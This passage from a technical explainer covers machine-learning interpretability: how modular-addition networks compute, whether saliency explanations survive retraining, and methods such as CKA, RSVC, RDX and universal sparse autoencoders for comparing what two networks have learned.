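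The doubling needs no multiplication. It can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values. The circuits in trained networks are more complicated than this, but their logits fit the same formula. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the logits for answer c are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both formulas are largest when c is the right answer. The extra factor in the pizza formula is zero when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the procedure can't distinguish the sums 8 and 10.

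Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that a pair on opposite sides of one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles it was 91.4 per cent, and with all six it was 100 per cent. A clock network reached 100 per cent with three circles.

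The extra factor can also distinguish the two procedures. After isolating single circles in the pizza network, Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the logits and the clock formula about 75 per cent. A second test compares the gradients of a logit with respect to the two inputs. The pizza procedure starts by averaging the inputs, so a small change to either has the same effect on the logit. The average similarity between the two gradients was 0.99 in the pizza network and 0.33 in the clock network.

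The procedure a network learned depended mainly on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied how far attention could depart from giving equal weight to both numbers. Networks with little freedom usually learned the pizza procedure, and those with more freedom usually learned the clock. Wider networks needed more freedom to learn the clock. Some networks near the boundary may combine the two, using the clock procedure on some circles and the pizza procedure on others.

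Clock and pizza networks give the same label to every possible input, so no accuracy test can distinguish them. But their logits differ, so their confidence on particular pairs also differs. They therefore fall between networks with identical outputs and networks that compute different labels outside the test set.

Even here, the explanation is incomplete. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. The others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks to future work. They also ran the ReLU layer on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but this does not show how it does so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out this gap, analyses the layer itself and describes its work as a form of numerical integration.

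### One procedure or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, a number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 must be 8. Each remainder narrows the number to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and only 8 is in both sets.

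Since 59 is prime, it can't be divided into equal steps in this way, but a network can come close. In one group of units in a pizza network from Zhong and colleagues, the activations rise and fall 15 times over the 59 numbers, or about once every 3.93 numbers. A unit that is strongly active for one number is therefore also strongly active for the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Each group raises the logits of a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and adding the logits from groups with different spacings gives one answer a clearly higher total than the rest. The paper finds the same pattern in a clock network. Once remapped, the pizza network's units look almost identical to the simple units in the paper's general account.

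The two accounts are compatible because they describe the networks at different levels. The difference between clocks and pizzas doesn't matter for explaining how the network combines many weak clues into one of 59 answers. But it does matter for predicting which sums will go wrong when part of the network is missing, because only the pizza procedure has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

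## Checking whether an explanation survives retraining

Suppose a faithful heatmap shows that a network's evidence for "husky" lies in the eyes. Someone who only wants to understand this network can stop there. But people often want to conclude more, for example that the eyes distinguish huskies from malamutes, or that next month's retrained classifier will also use them. Equally accurate networks can use different evidence, so testing these conclusions requires training more networks and explaining how they classify the same photographs.

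### The procedure

1. Retrain the network several times with the same architecture, settings and training images but different seeds. To find out which kind of randomness matters, change only the starting weights, only the order of the images or only the dropout.
2. Discard any network whose accuracy falls below a threshold. Otherwise an explanation may differ just because one network is worse.
3. Explain the same test images with the same method, using only images to which the networks give the same label.
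4. Compare the explanations image by image.
5. Measure how much the explanations vary for reasons unrelated to retraining.

Contrastive explanations can complicate the third step because, in Wang and Wang's formula, the weight of each competing class depends on the network's logits. Two networks could therefore get different husky maps because one ranks the malamute second and the other ranks the Eskimo dog second. Mapping the difference between the husky and malamute logits in every network avoids this.

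The fifth step matters most for methods that use random sampling. LIME, for example, hides random combinations of image regions and fits a linear formula to the changes in the output, so two runs on one network can give different answers. Parajuli and Racharak (2025), in *A Framework for Identifying Underspecification in Image Classification Pipeline Using Post-Hoc Analyzer*, used LIME to compare retrained networks. They acknowledge that its randomness makes their results less robust, but they don't compare repeated runs on the same network. If two runs on one network overlap by 0.80 and runs on two networks overlap by 0.75, retraining has changed little. If two runs on one network overlap by 0.98 instead, most of the difference comes from the networks.

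Even unrelated maps overlap somewhat, so a lower reference point is useful too. Mismatched photographs provide one, which Tredowicz and colleagues used when comparing their scorecard surrogates.

### Telling networks apart by their explanations

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed a measure of explanation consistency. They pool the explanations from two networks and train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell which network each explanation came from. If its accuracy is M, the separability of the two networks is

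S = 2 · |M − 0.5|

and the consistency of a set of networks is

C = 1 − the average of S over all pairs

If the classifier can only guess, M is 0.5 and the consistency is 1. If it is always right, the consistency is 0.

In one test, Watson and colleagues trained four small convolutional networks on MNIST, changing only the seed. They explained each network with SHAP, which estimates a pixel's contribution by averaging its effect over many combinations of other pixels. For one pair, the logistic regression reached an accuracy of 0.975, which gives a separability of 2 × (0.975 − 0.5) = 0.95 and a consistency of 0.05. The other five pairs gave accuracies between 0.973 and 0.979. Yet networks of this design all classify about 99 per cent of the digits correctly.

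The table gives scores for some of the models they tested, averaged over the seeds, data orders and dropout rates they tried.

| Model | Images | Explanation | Accuracy (%) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | MNIST | SHAP | 99.0 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-18 | MNIST | SHAP | 99.4 | 0.00 |
| GaborNet | MNIST | SHAP | 95.0 | 0.00 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | MNIST | SHAP | 99.1 | 0.22 |
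| Support vector machine | MNIST | SHAP | 94.1 | 0.94 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | SHAP | 75.7 | 0.33 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | Integrated gradients | 75.7 | 0.17 |
| Ensemble of three DenseNets | Chest X-rays | SHAP | 80.8 | 0.34 |

The X-ray task has two classes, with and without oedema (a build-up of fluid). The explanations of retrained DenseNets differed over the lungs and heart, where a doctor would look, and also in the background.

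Watson and colleagues summarise their results as a consistency of about 33 per cent for deep networks and 94 per cent for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. The first figure comes from DenseNets on X-rays and the second from support vector machines on digits. On digits alone the gap is wider, since no deep model scored above 0.22. The support vector machine is less accurate than most of the networks, but that doesn't explain its consistency, because GaborNet was almost as inaccurate and scored 0. A more likely reason is that training a support vector machine has a single best solution, so the random seed has little effect.

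### What the consistency score can miss

Watson and colleagues chose a classifier because they wanted a measure that detects small changes, but it may detect changes too small to matter. Suppose network B's heatmaps are identical to network A's except for a slightly higher value in one corner pixel of every map. A linear classifier could learn to tell the two networks' maps apart perfectly by checking that pixel, so the consistency would be 0, although no viewer would notice the difference. ResNet-18's score of 0 therefore shows that the networks' explanations differ reliably somewhere, but they may still highlight the same parts of a digit.

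The score can also be too high. Suppose network A uses the ears on half of the husky photographs and the eyes on the rest, while network B does the opposite. The networks use different features on every photograph, but their pooled maps look the same. The logistic regression is given each map without its photograph, so it does no better than chance, and the consistency is a perfect 1.

Another problem is that Watson and colleagues describe M as the average training accuracy from 10-fold cross-validation, which leaves it unclear whether they scored the classifier on explanations it had not seen. Scoring it on its own training examples would inflate the separability, because a linear classifier with d inputs can usually separate any d + 1 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. The limit is 785 explanations for an MNIST digit, but 50,177 for a single-channel image of 224 by 224 pixels.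 Two networks and the 10,000 MNIST test images give 20,000 explanations, far too many to memorise with 784 pixels, so the MNIST result is probably sound. The X-ray scores are more doubtful, and testing the classifier on explanations of new images would show whether they are inflated.

Watson and colleagues also compared networks with themselves. The classifier's accuracy was 0.5, as it should be, and the other distance measures were exactly 0, so the two sets of explanations were evidently identical. This control therefore can't measure how much SHAP varies from run to run, and it can't detect memorisation, because no classifier can separate identical maps. The researchers also measured how well the explanations predicted the effect of changing the image. Across models, the quality of these predictions correlated only weakly with consistency, which they take as evidence that the inconsistency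 comes from the networks. That is plausible, but running SHAP twice on the same network would have tested it directly.

### Comparing maps image by image

Comparing two maps of the same photograph directly avoids both problems in the husky examples. Apicella and colleagues take the k highest-scoring pixels in each map and calculate the share that appear in both. When k is 10 per cent of the pixels, two random maps share 10 per cent of their top pixels on average, so that is the baseline for judging a result.

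They trained pools of 100 small ResNets on two image datasets with ten classes each, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). One pool varied only the starting weights, one only the data order, one only the dropout, and one all three. They compared maps only where two networks gave the same label. On three datasets of tables, changing the starting weights usually reduced the overlap more than changing the data order or the dropout. The source of randomness made less difference on images, where the overlap also hardly changed when they widened the accepted margin of accuracy from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, so a stricter margin wouldn't have made the explanations agree.

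Parajuli and Racharak trained ten networks with different seeds on each of three datasets. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, and DenseNet-121 for Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) and for photographs of cats and dogs. For images that every network classified correctly, they turned the LIME and SHAP maps into black-and-white masks and measured the distance between the masks. Changing the seed changed the explanations, though less than changing the architecture did. The DenseNets had pretrained weights, so the seed presumably affected only the layers added on top.

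In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) deliberately retrained only the last layers. They kept six pretrained networks fixed and trained ten small output networks on each to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images, a rating task with no classes. Grad-CAM maps were typically stable within an architecture but agreed only weakly between architectures. All ten output networks for an architecture used the same pretrained features, so the stability doesn't show whether another round of pretraining would have produced different features.

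These tests require a lot of computation when there are many classes. Parajuli and Racharak ran each network about 1,000 times to explain one image, and used 50 images per class. At that rate, testing one explanation method on ten networks would take about 5 million runs with ten classes and 500 million with 1,000 classes. They warn that their approach may require too much computation for datasets with many classes.

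Gradient-based maps take much less compute, and Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, compared them on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They trained two ResNet-50s, each on a different set of 500,000 training images, and made maps of the same test photographs with both. The table gives two measures of agreement. Structural similarity compares the general appearance of two maps and is 1 if they are identical. The overlap is the number of pixels among the brightest 500 in both maps, divided by the number among the brightest 500 in at least one.

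| Method | Structural similarity | Overlap | Overlap after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.163 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.270 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.110 | 0.158 |

For Grad-CAM, an overlap of 0.110 means that the two maps share about 99 of their 500 brightest pixels. That is far more than the five or so that two random maps of 224 by 224 pixels would share, but about four fifths of the brightest pixels still differ. The same two networks look very consistent by structural similarity, because Grad-CAM maps are smooth patches that resemble one another even when their peaks are in different places. A claim that two networks' explanations are "87 per cent similar" therefore means little without the name of the measure.

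The two networks learned from different photographs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. It is still a realistic test for anyone who expects to retrain a classifier on new data.

Coarser descriptions may survive retraining better. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), the most repeatable method was XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that correlations between region scores were stable across seeds, even though individual heatmaps can vary.

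### Stability without faithfulness

The last column of the table shows the effect of smoothing the maps as SmoothGrad does, here with 100 noisy copies. Ye and Farnia prove an upper limit on how much a smoothed gradient map can depend on the training data, and this limit falls as the noise increases. They also prove a limit on how far the smoothed map can be from the original, and this limit rises in proportion to the noise. Their experiments on ImageNet agreed with both results. Smoothing makes explanations more consistent partly by removing detail that was true of one network.

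A method that ignored the network would give the same explanations after retraining. Guided backpropagation comes close, since its maps hardly change even when the weights are random. So consistency is worth measuring only for methods that have passed tests of faithfulness.

Patch decoding can lead to the opposite mistake. *The Explainability Illusion* shows that the method's maps can reverse while the network's output stays exactly the same, so a large change in the maps after retraining may be unrelated to the evidence the network uses.

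### One explanation or several

An average overlap of 0.5 could mean that all the networks differ a little, or that half of them use the ears and half use the eyes. Bensmail designed EvoXplain to tell these cases apart by sorting the explanations of many retrained models into clusters. The experiments used tables of data with two classes, not images.

In the main experiment, Bensmail fitted logistic regressions to measurements of breast tumours to predict which were malignant. Bensmail divided the data in ten ways and, for each, did 1,000 training runs with different strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. EvoXplain found two clusters of runs every time. In one division of the data, the clusters contained 663 and 337 runs, and both had an accuracy of about 96 per cent. In another, a typical model from one cluster gave a tumour a 0.72 probability of being malignant, while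 a typical model from the other gave the same tumour a probability of 0.04.

This variation came from the regularisation strength, not from randomness in training. The fitting program always returns the same model for a given dataset and regularisation strength, and when Bensmail fixed the strength, only one cluster remained. An apparently harmless setting can therefore change the explanation, and someone who varied only the seed would have missed this.

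The number of clusters is also weak evidence. Before clustering, EvoXplain subtracts the average explanation from each explanation and rescales the remainder to length one. This step would produce two tight clusters even if the explanations were spread evenly along a straight line. Bensmail's plots show the explanations lying along a smooth curve, so the two clusters may be the ends of a continuous range.

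Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, studied models that choose among 12 driving actions using a description of how the objects in a traffic scene are placed and moving, rather than pixels. They ranked the input features by importance for each model and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all rankings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. W averaged 0.32 for 100 tree-based models and 0.07 for 32 neural networks. These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement, because W counts the order of all of the about 40 features, including many that hardly matter. The tree-based models agreed much more closely on which few features were most important.

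### Averaging over several networks

One remedy is to average the explanations of several networks. If an ensemble's logit is the average of its members' logits, its gradient is the average of their gradients. The average of the members' gradient maps is therefore a correct gradient map of the ensemble, but it may not describe any of its members.

Suppose ten networks all label a photograph "husky". In five of them, the ears contribute 2 to the logit and the eyes contribute 0, and in the other five the contributions are reversed. The average map gives 1 to each region, which suggests that a network uses both equally. Covering the ears would lower the average logit of the ten networks by 1, as the map implies, but it would lower a single network's logit by either 2 or 0. Someone who deploys one of the ten and shows users the average map therefore gives them a false explanation.

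The average map describes a typical network fairly well if the maps differ only slightly around a common pattern. It fails if they form separate groups, and it can fail if they lie along a curve, because the average of points on a curve is usually not on it. In Bensmail's tumour experiment, the average explanation fell between the two clusters, where there were few explanations.

Deploying the whole ensemble makes the average map an accurate explanation of the deployed model, but it requires training and running all the networks. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, measured how many networks an ensemble needs for its explanations to be consistent. They trained 1,000 small networks on each of five two-class financial datasets, changing only the starting weights. They then built separate ensembles and counted how often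 two of them identified the same five most important features for a person, with the same signs. The table gives results for SmoothGrad.

| Dataset | Features | Single networks | Ensembles of four | Ensembles of four, with extra variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 57% | 75% | 83% |
| Home-equity loans | 23 | 6% | 25% | 55% |
| Default Credit | 90 | 0% | 4% | 11% |

Ley and colleagues make the extra variants from the four trained networks in two ways. They add small random changes to a network's weights, and they train low-loss paths between pairs of networks and pick further networks from those paths. With plain gradients on the home-equity data, reaching about 40 per cent agreement took 12 ordinary networks, or two with the extra variants. The variants reduce the number of networks to train separately, but each prediction still requires running all the variants.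 Too much random change can also raise agreement while lowering accuracy.

Exact agreement was rare on the dataset with 90 features, and a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels. Watson and colleagues' ensembles of three DenseNets were more accurate than single DenseNets, but their explanations were only about as consistent. Image classifiers may need much larger ensembles, or explanations in terms of regions rather than single pixels.

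### Reconciling networks that disagree

In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) bring the predictions of good models closer together. Their main procedure finds the two models whose probabilities differ most on a labelled validation set, then picks out the cases where one model's probability exceeds the other's by more than a chosen amount. It takes the model that is less accurate on those cases and moves its probabilities towards the correct labels and the average of all the models. New cases get the same correction if the two models disagree about them in the same direction. The procedure repeats until no pair differs much or no correction helps.

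The procedure often reduced disagreement to almost nothing while accuracy stayed competitive. It needs extra labelled data, and Haghighat and colleagues developed it for two classes. It aligns only the predictions, so two networks may both give "husky" a probability of 0.8 after the correction while one still uses the ears and the other the eyes. A heatmap of either original network also leaves out the correction, so it no longer fully explains the final probability. Haghighat and colleagues suggest fitting a single readable model to the reconciled predictions, but like any surrogate, that model could match them while using different evidence.

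### Reporting the spread

Reporting the disagreement between networks takes less work than removing it, since anyone who has averaged the maps already has the data. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting an average explanation with its standard deviation across networks, or with the share of networks in which each feature is among the most important. They also advise treating images on which good networks disagree strongly as uncertain cases.

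In the ten husky networks, the ears have an average contribution of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If their contribution had been between 0.9 and 1.1 in every network, the average would still be about 1, but the standard deviation would be at most 0.1. The larger standard deviation is a sign that the average may be misleading, but readers can't tell from it that the networks form two groups. To show this, the report should include a typical map from each group and the number of networks in that group.

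A small number of retrained networks can miss a group altogether. If one network in ten relies on the snow behind the husky, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of ten retrained networks will. With 30 networks, the chance falls to 4 per cent.

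## Comparing what two networks have learned

To find out what one network has learned that another hasn't, researchers run both on the same images and compare their representations, which contain every distinction the output layer can use. Retraining tests can't show this, though they can show that two networks rely on different parts of a photograph.

### Matching units

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether several networks trained on the same task learn the same features. The units come in a different order in each network, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They correlated the activations of units in one network with those of units in another over the same ImageNet photographs and looked for the best one-to-one pairing.

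Suppose network A has units A1 and A2, and network B has units B1 and B2. A1 has a correlation of 0.9 with B1 and 0.7 with B2, while A2 has a correlation of 0.8 with B1 and 0.3 with B2. If we matched each unit in A with its most correlated unit in B, both would be matched with B1. The best one-to-one pairing matches A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total correlation of 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5, compared with 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 for the other pairing.

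Li and colleagues also tried looser comparisons, such as predicting one unit from a few units of the other network. According to a summary in *Agent Embeddings* (2018), the networks reliably learned similar edge detectors in their early layers, while more semantic features sometimes differed. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues searched many models for "Rosetta Neurons" whose activations correlate across all of them. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) points out that this method finds recurring features but doesn't identify the neurons that make two networks differ.

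A unit without a partner isn't good evidence of a difference either. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) starts from the idea that a network can represent more features than it has units by mixing several features in each unit, which researchers call superposition. Suppose network A has a unit for pointed ears, and network B has one that responds equally to pointed ears, wheels and stripes. If the three features vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between the two units is 1/√3, or about 0.58, even if both networks represent all three features perfectly. For a unit that mixes n features, the correlation is 1/√n.

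Longon and colleagues trained pairs of tiny networks, differing only in their random seed, to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in a pair mixed their shared features differently, and almost no unit had a correlation of 0.5 or more with any unit in the other network. The team then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network to separate the mixtures. For the pairs with 16 and 32 units, the autoencoder features matched much better than the units had, and with 32 units the match was nearly perfect.

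Longon and colleagues repeated this with pairs of ResNet-50s and pairs of vision transformers, training the two networks in each pair on ImageNet from different seeds. In a deep layer of both designs, the autoencoder features again matched better than the units. In a middle layer of ResNet-50 they matched worse, perhaps because the features there are simple enough that the autoencoder mostly adds errors. Nobody knows the true features of an ImageNet network, so Longon and colleagues can't rule out that the autoencoders created some of the agreement.

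### A single number for a whole layer

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids pairing units by comparing how two networks arrange the same photographs. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let X be a table of network A's activations, with a row for each photograph and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same for network B. After subtracting each column's average, compute

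K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

Each entry of the table K is the dot product of network A's representations of two photographs, so it measures how similar the two photographs are in that network. ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in K and L, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It ranges from 0 to 1, and reordering or rotating a network's units doesn't change it.

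If two copies of a network start from different random weights, a good similarity measure should give layer 5 of one its highest score with layer 5 of the other. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that CKA does this where several older measures fail.

However, a high score can hide a difference that matters a great deal. Suppose two networks represent three photographs with two numbers each.

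| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Malamute | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Flute | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) |

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is 36, ‖K‖ is 6 and ‖L‖ is 6.32, so the CKA is 0.95, even though network B easily separates the husky from the malamute and network A can't distinguish them at all. The score depends mostly on the distance between dogs and flutes. With 1,000 classes, most pairs of photographs are as different as a dog and a flute, so CKA mostly measures how well two networks agree on distinctions that no user needs explained.

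*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) adds that the score doesn't identify which features two representations share. Two representations can be similar overall even if they contain different features, and related features don't guarantee overall similarity.

### Do networks converge as they grow?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that the representations of different models become more alike as the models grow, even when one model processes images and another processes text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If it is true, an explanation of one large classifier is more likely to apply to another.

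*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the recent objections. For example, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that a model's width and depth can inflate similarity scores, and that models mainly share local structure, meaning which images are close neighbours.

Width can have this effect on CKA even when two networks have nothing in common. If their activations are independent random numbers, their average CKA is about d/(d + n), where d is the number of units in each network and n is the number of photographs. With 1,000 photographs, the average score is 0.09 for networks of 100 units, 0.50 for 1,000 units and 0.80 for 4,000 units. A plot of this score against network size would therefore seem to show convergence. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists an unbiased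 variant of CKA that corrects for this.

Huh and colleagues also used a variant, described in *RL's Razor* (2025), that counts only pairs of images that are near neighbours in both networks. Local measures are better at detecting the kind of difference in the husky example. With many photographs of each breed, a husky's nearest neighbours would be other huskies in network B but a mixture of both breeds in network A.

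Other critics question how widely the hypothesis holds. Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue that similar behaviour can arise from very different representations. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2025) found that representations of images and text align only when the images and text share enough information. Even if large networks converge on average, someone comparing two particular classifiers still needs to know where they differ.

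### Predicting one network's concepts from the other

RSVC, the method that Kondapaneni and colleagues propose, compares two networks one concept at a time. For each class, it works as follows.

1. Extract ten concepts from network A with CRAFT's method, using small patches of the photographs. This gives the amount of each concept in each patch.
2. Run the same patches through network B and fit a linear formula that predicts these amounts from B's activations. A penalty pushes most of the formula's weights to zero.
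3. Correlate the predicted amounts with the real ones on new photographs.
4. Exchange the two networks and repeat.

Matching the two networks' concepts directly would take less work but could miss real agreement. If network A has a single concept for a dog's ears and snout, and network B has a separate concept for each, neither of B's concepts matches A's well. But B's activations are still enough to predict A's concept.

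A low correlation matters only if the concept affects A's decisions. To test this, RSVC replaces the real amounts of one concept with the amounts predicted from B. It then rebuilds A's activations from its concepts and runs A's output layer on them. Because the prediction formula introduces some error, RSVC compares the result with a second version that uses amounts predicted from A's own activations. Replacing an important concept changed A's logits and labels more when the concept was hard to predict from B. Replacing an unimportant concept had almost no effect on the logits, however poor the prediction.

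Kondapaneni and colleagues first tested the method on two networks that they had trained to differ in a known way. Both were ResNet-18s trained on bird photographs, some with a small pink square added. For the first network, the square appeared on 70 per cent of the photographs of the common eider, a sea duck, and on no others. For the second, it appeared on half of all photographs, so it carried no information about the species. Both networks classified about 34 per cent of photographs correctly. The second network's activations did not predict the first network's pink-square concept (the correlation was about zero), but they predicted two other eider concepts well.

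They also compared two pairs of standard networks with roughly equal accuracy. ResNet-50 gets 79.8 per cent of ImageNet photographs right, and a small vision transformer gets 81.3 per cent. Most of their concepts had correlations above 0.6, but a few important ones had much lower correlations. For the class "barbell", ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The formula fitted to the transformer's activations overestimated this concept in pictures of weight plates and underestimated it in pictures of people beside the equipment. The transformer had a concept for mixed fruit including strawberries that ResNet-50's activations couldn't reproduce.

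The second pair was DINO and MAE, two vision transformers pretrained without labels by different methods and then fine-tuned on bird species. Both were 71.2 per cent accurate, and their concepts had an average correlation of 0.80. Almost none of the important concepts had a low correlation. But small drops in similarity changed this pair's outputs about as much as larger drops did for the other pairs, so a high average correlation doesn't guarantee similar decisions.

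Changing only the seed had less effect. Two copies of DINO fine-tuned with different seeds had an average correlation of 0.89, although they began from the same pretrained weights. Two ResNet-18s trained from scratch with different seeds also had highly similar concepts. Adding photographs of cars to one network's training data greatly increased the number of dissimilar concepts.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the large differences between the heatmaps of retrained networks, because the two methods measure different things. RSVC tests whether network B's activations contain the information in one of A's concepts, while a heatmap reflects how much the output depends on each region of the image. Two networks may both detect ears and eyes, with one relying mostly on the ears and the other mostly on the eyes. RSVC would then give high scores in both directions, and the replacement test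 wouldn't reveal the difference, because it never runs B's output layer on A's concepts.

A low score can also be misleading, because network B may represent the concept in superposition, where a linear formula can't fully recover it. The transformer may therefore have learned more about lifting barbells than its score indicates. The number of dissimilar concepts also depends on the settings. It rose disproportionately when Kondapaneni and colleagues extracted 20 concepts per class instead of 10.

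### Images that only one network groups together

After finding a difference between two networks, a method still has to show people what it is. Methods usually display the images in which a concept is strongest, but this often fails because two networks can respond similarly to the clearest examples and differently to the rest.

*Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) demonstrates this with a small network that sorts MNIST images of 3, 5 and 8. The paper compares the network after one pass over the training data, when it was 94 per cent accurate, with the same network after five passes, when it was 98 per cent accurate. Non-negative matrix factorization found nearly the same concepts in both, with effectively identical example images. Sparse autoencoders and a standard clustering method didn't explain the difference either. The two versions differed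 mainly in how they represented digits the earlier one was uncertain about, and such digits are never the strongest examples of a concept.

Their own method, RDX, looks for images that are close together in one network and far apart in the other. For each image i, it ranks all the other images by distance. Let aᵢⱼ be the rank of image j in network A and bᵢⱼ its rank in network B. The difference is

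Gᵢⱼ = tanh(γ · (aᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ) / min(aᵢⱼ, bᵢⱼ))

A negative value means the two images are closer in A. Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to changes among near neighbours. If an image moves from 500th place in A to 600th in B, the fraction is −0.2, but if it moves from 1st to 101st, the fraction is −100. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, and γ sets how quickly it approaches those limits. RDX then clusters the images by these values and displays a small grid of images from each cluster.

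On the digits, the grids showed 3s, 5s and 8s in certain handwriting styles that the 94 per cent version grouped together and the 98 per cent version kept apart. They also showed clusters of difficult 3s and 5s that only the 98 per cent version had formed. This is more useful than two identical sets of clear digits, though the comparison was between two stages of one training run with different accuracies, not two equally good networks.

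RDX also recovered differences that the researchers had introduced on purpose. In one test, they represented each CUB photograph by its scores on 112 bird attributes and then deleted the score for spotted wings. The grids showed birds with and without spots that only the version missing this score mixed together.

In a numerical comparison, RDX beat every alternative at finding pairs of images that are closer together in one network than in the other. The comparison favors RDX, which selects its images by almost the same criterion. Kondapaneni and colleagues themselves advise against relying on the score without looking at the images.

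The differences RDX finds may also have no effect on the label, because the method doesn't use the output layer. When the researchers compared CLIP with a version fine-tuned on photographs of plants and animals, only some of the differences RDX found for maple trees corresponded to differences in classification.

RDX needs the distance between every pair of images, and it has been used on about 5,000 images. The 50,000 ImageNet validation images would require 2.5 billion distances per network. The tests on large models therefore used only two to four easily confused classes at a time. On three kinds of primate, for instance, RDX showed that DINOv2 separates tan gibbons from gibbons with white fur on the chin, while the older DINO mixes them. Someone who already knows which classes are the problem, such as huskies and malamutes, can use RDX directly. RSVC is better suited to finding those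 classes, since it compared two ResNets on all 1,000 ImageNet classes in about 20 hours on one graphics card.

### One dictionary for several networks

RSVC extracts a separate set of concepts from each network and then has to relate the two sets. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, learn a single dictionary for several networks at once. Each network i has its own encoder, which turns its activations xᵢ into a shared list of feature values f, and its own decoder Dᵢ. At each training step, the program picks one network at random, computes f from that network's activations, and uses f to reconstruct the activations of every network:

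loss = ‖x₁ − D₁f‖ + ‖x₂ − D₂f‖ + ‖x₃ − D₃f‖

Feature 500 therefore has to mean much the same thing in all three networks, or the reconstructions will be poor.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained one dictionary of 6,144 features for DINOv2, SigLIP (which, like CLIP, learns from pairs of images and texts) and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three networks. These ranged from colours and curves to the faces of animals in a group. Others were active almost only in DINOv2, including several for lines that converge with perspective and for the tilt of a scene.

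Features that are active equally often in all three networks can still be active on different images. When a feature was active in DINOv2, it was active on the same input in all three networks only about 27 per cent of the time. The figure was 33 per cent for the ImageNet transformer and 34 per cent for SigLIP. The loss also rewards features that help reconstruct all three networks, so the networks probably share less than the dictionary suggests.

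A further problem for any comparison based on autoencoders is that the features they learn depend partly on their random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seed on the same activations of a language model. They matched the features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30 per cent were shared. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features per autoencoder, 42 per cent were shared.

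Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so they weren't just noise. Even with nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and the popular TopK design was less stable than the older ReLU design.

Thasarathan and colleagues report the closest figures for vision. They compared their universal dictionary with an ordinary autoencoder trained separately on each network, and counted two features as a match when their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5. They found matches for 23 per cent of the universal features for SigLIP, 26 per cent for DINOv2 and 38 per cent for the ImageNet transformer. The two kinds of autoencoder have different training objectives, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the seed.

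A comparison of two networks needs a baseline, as do heatmap methods that use random sampling. The baseline here is the overlap between two autoencoders trained on the same network.

### What 162 vision models share

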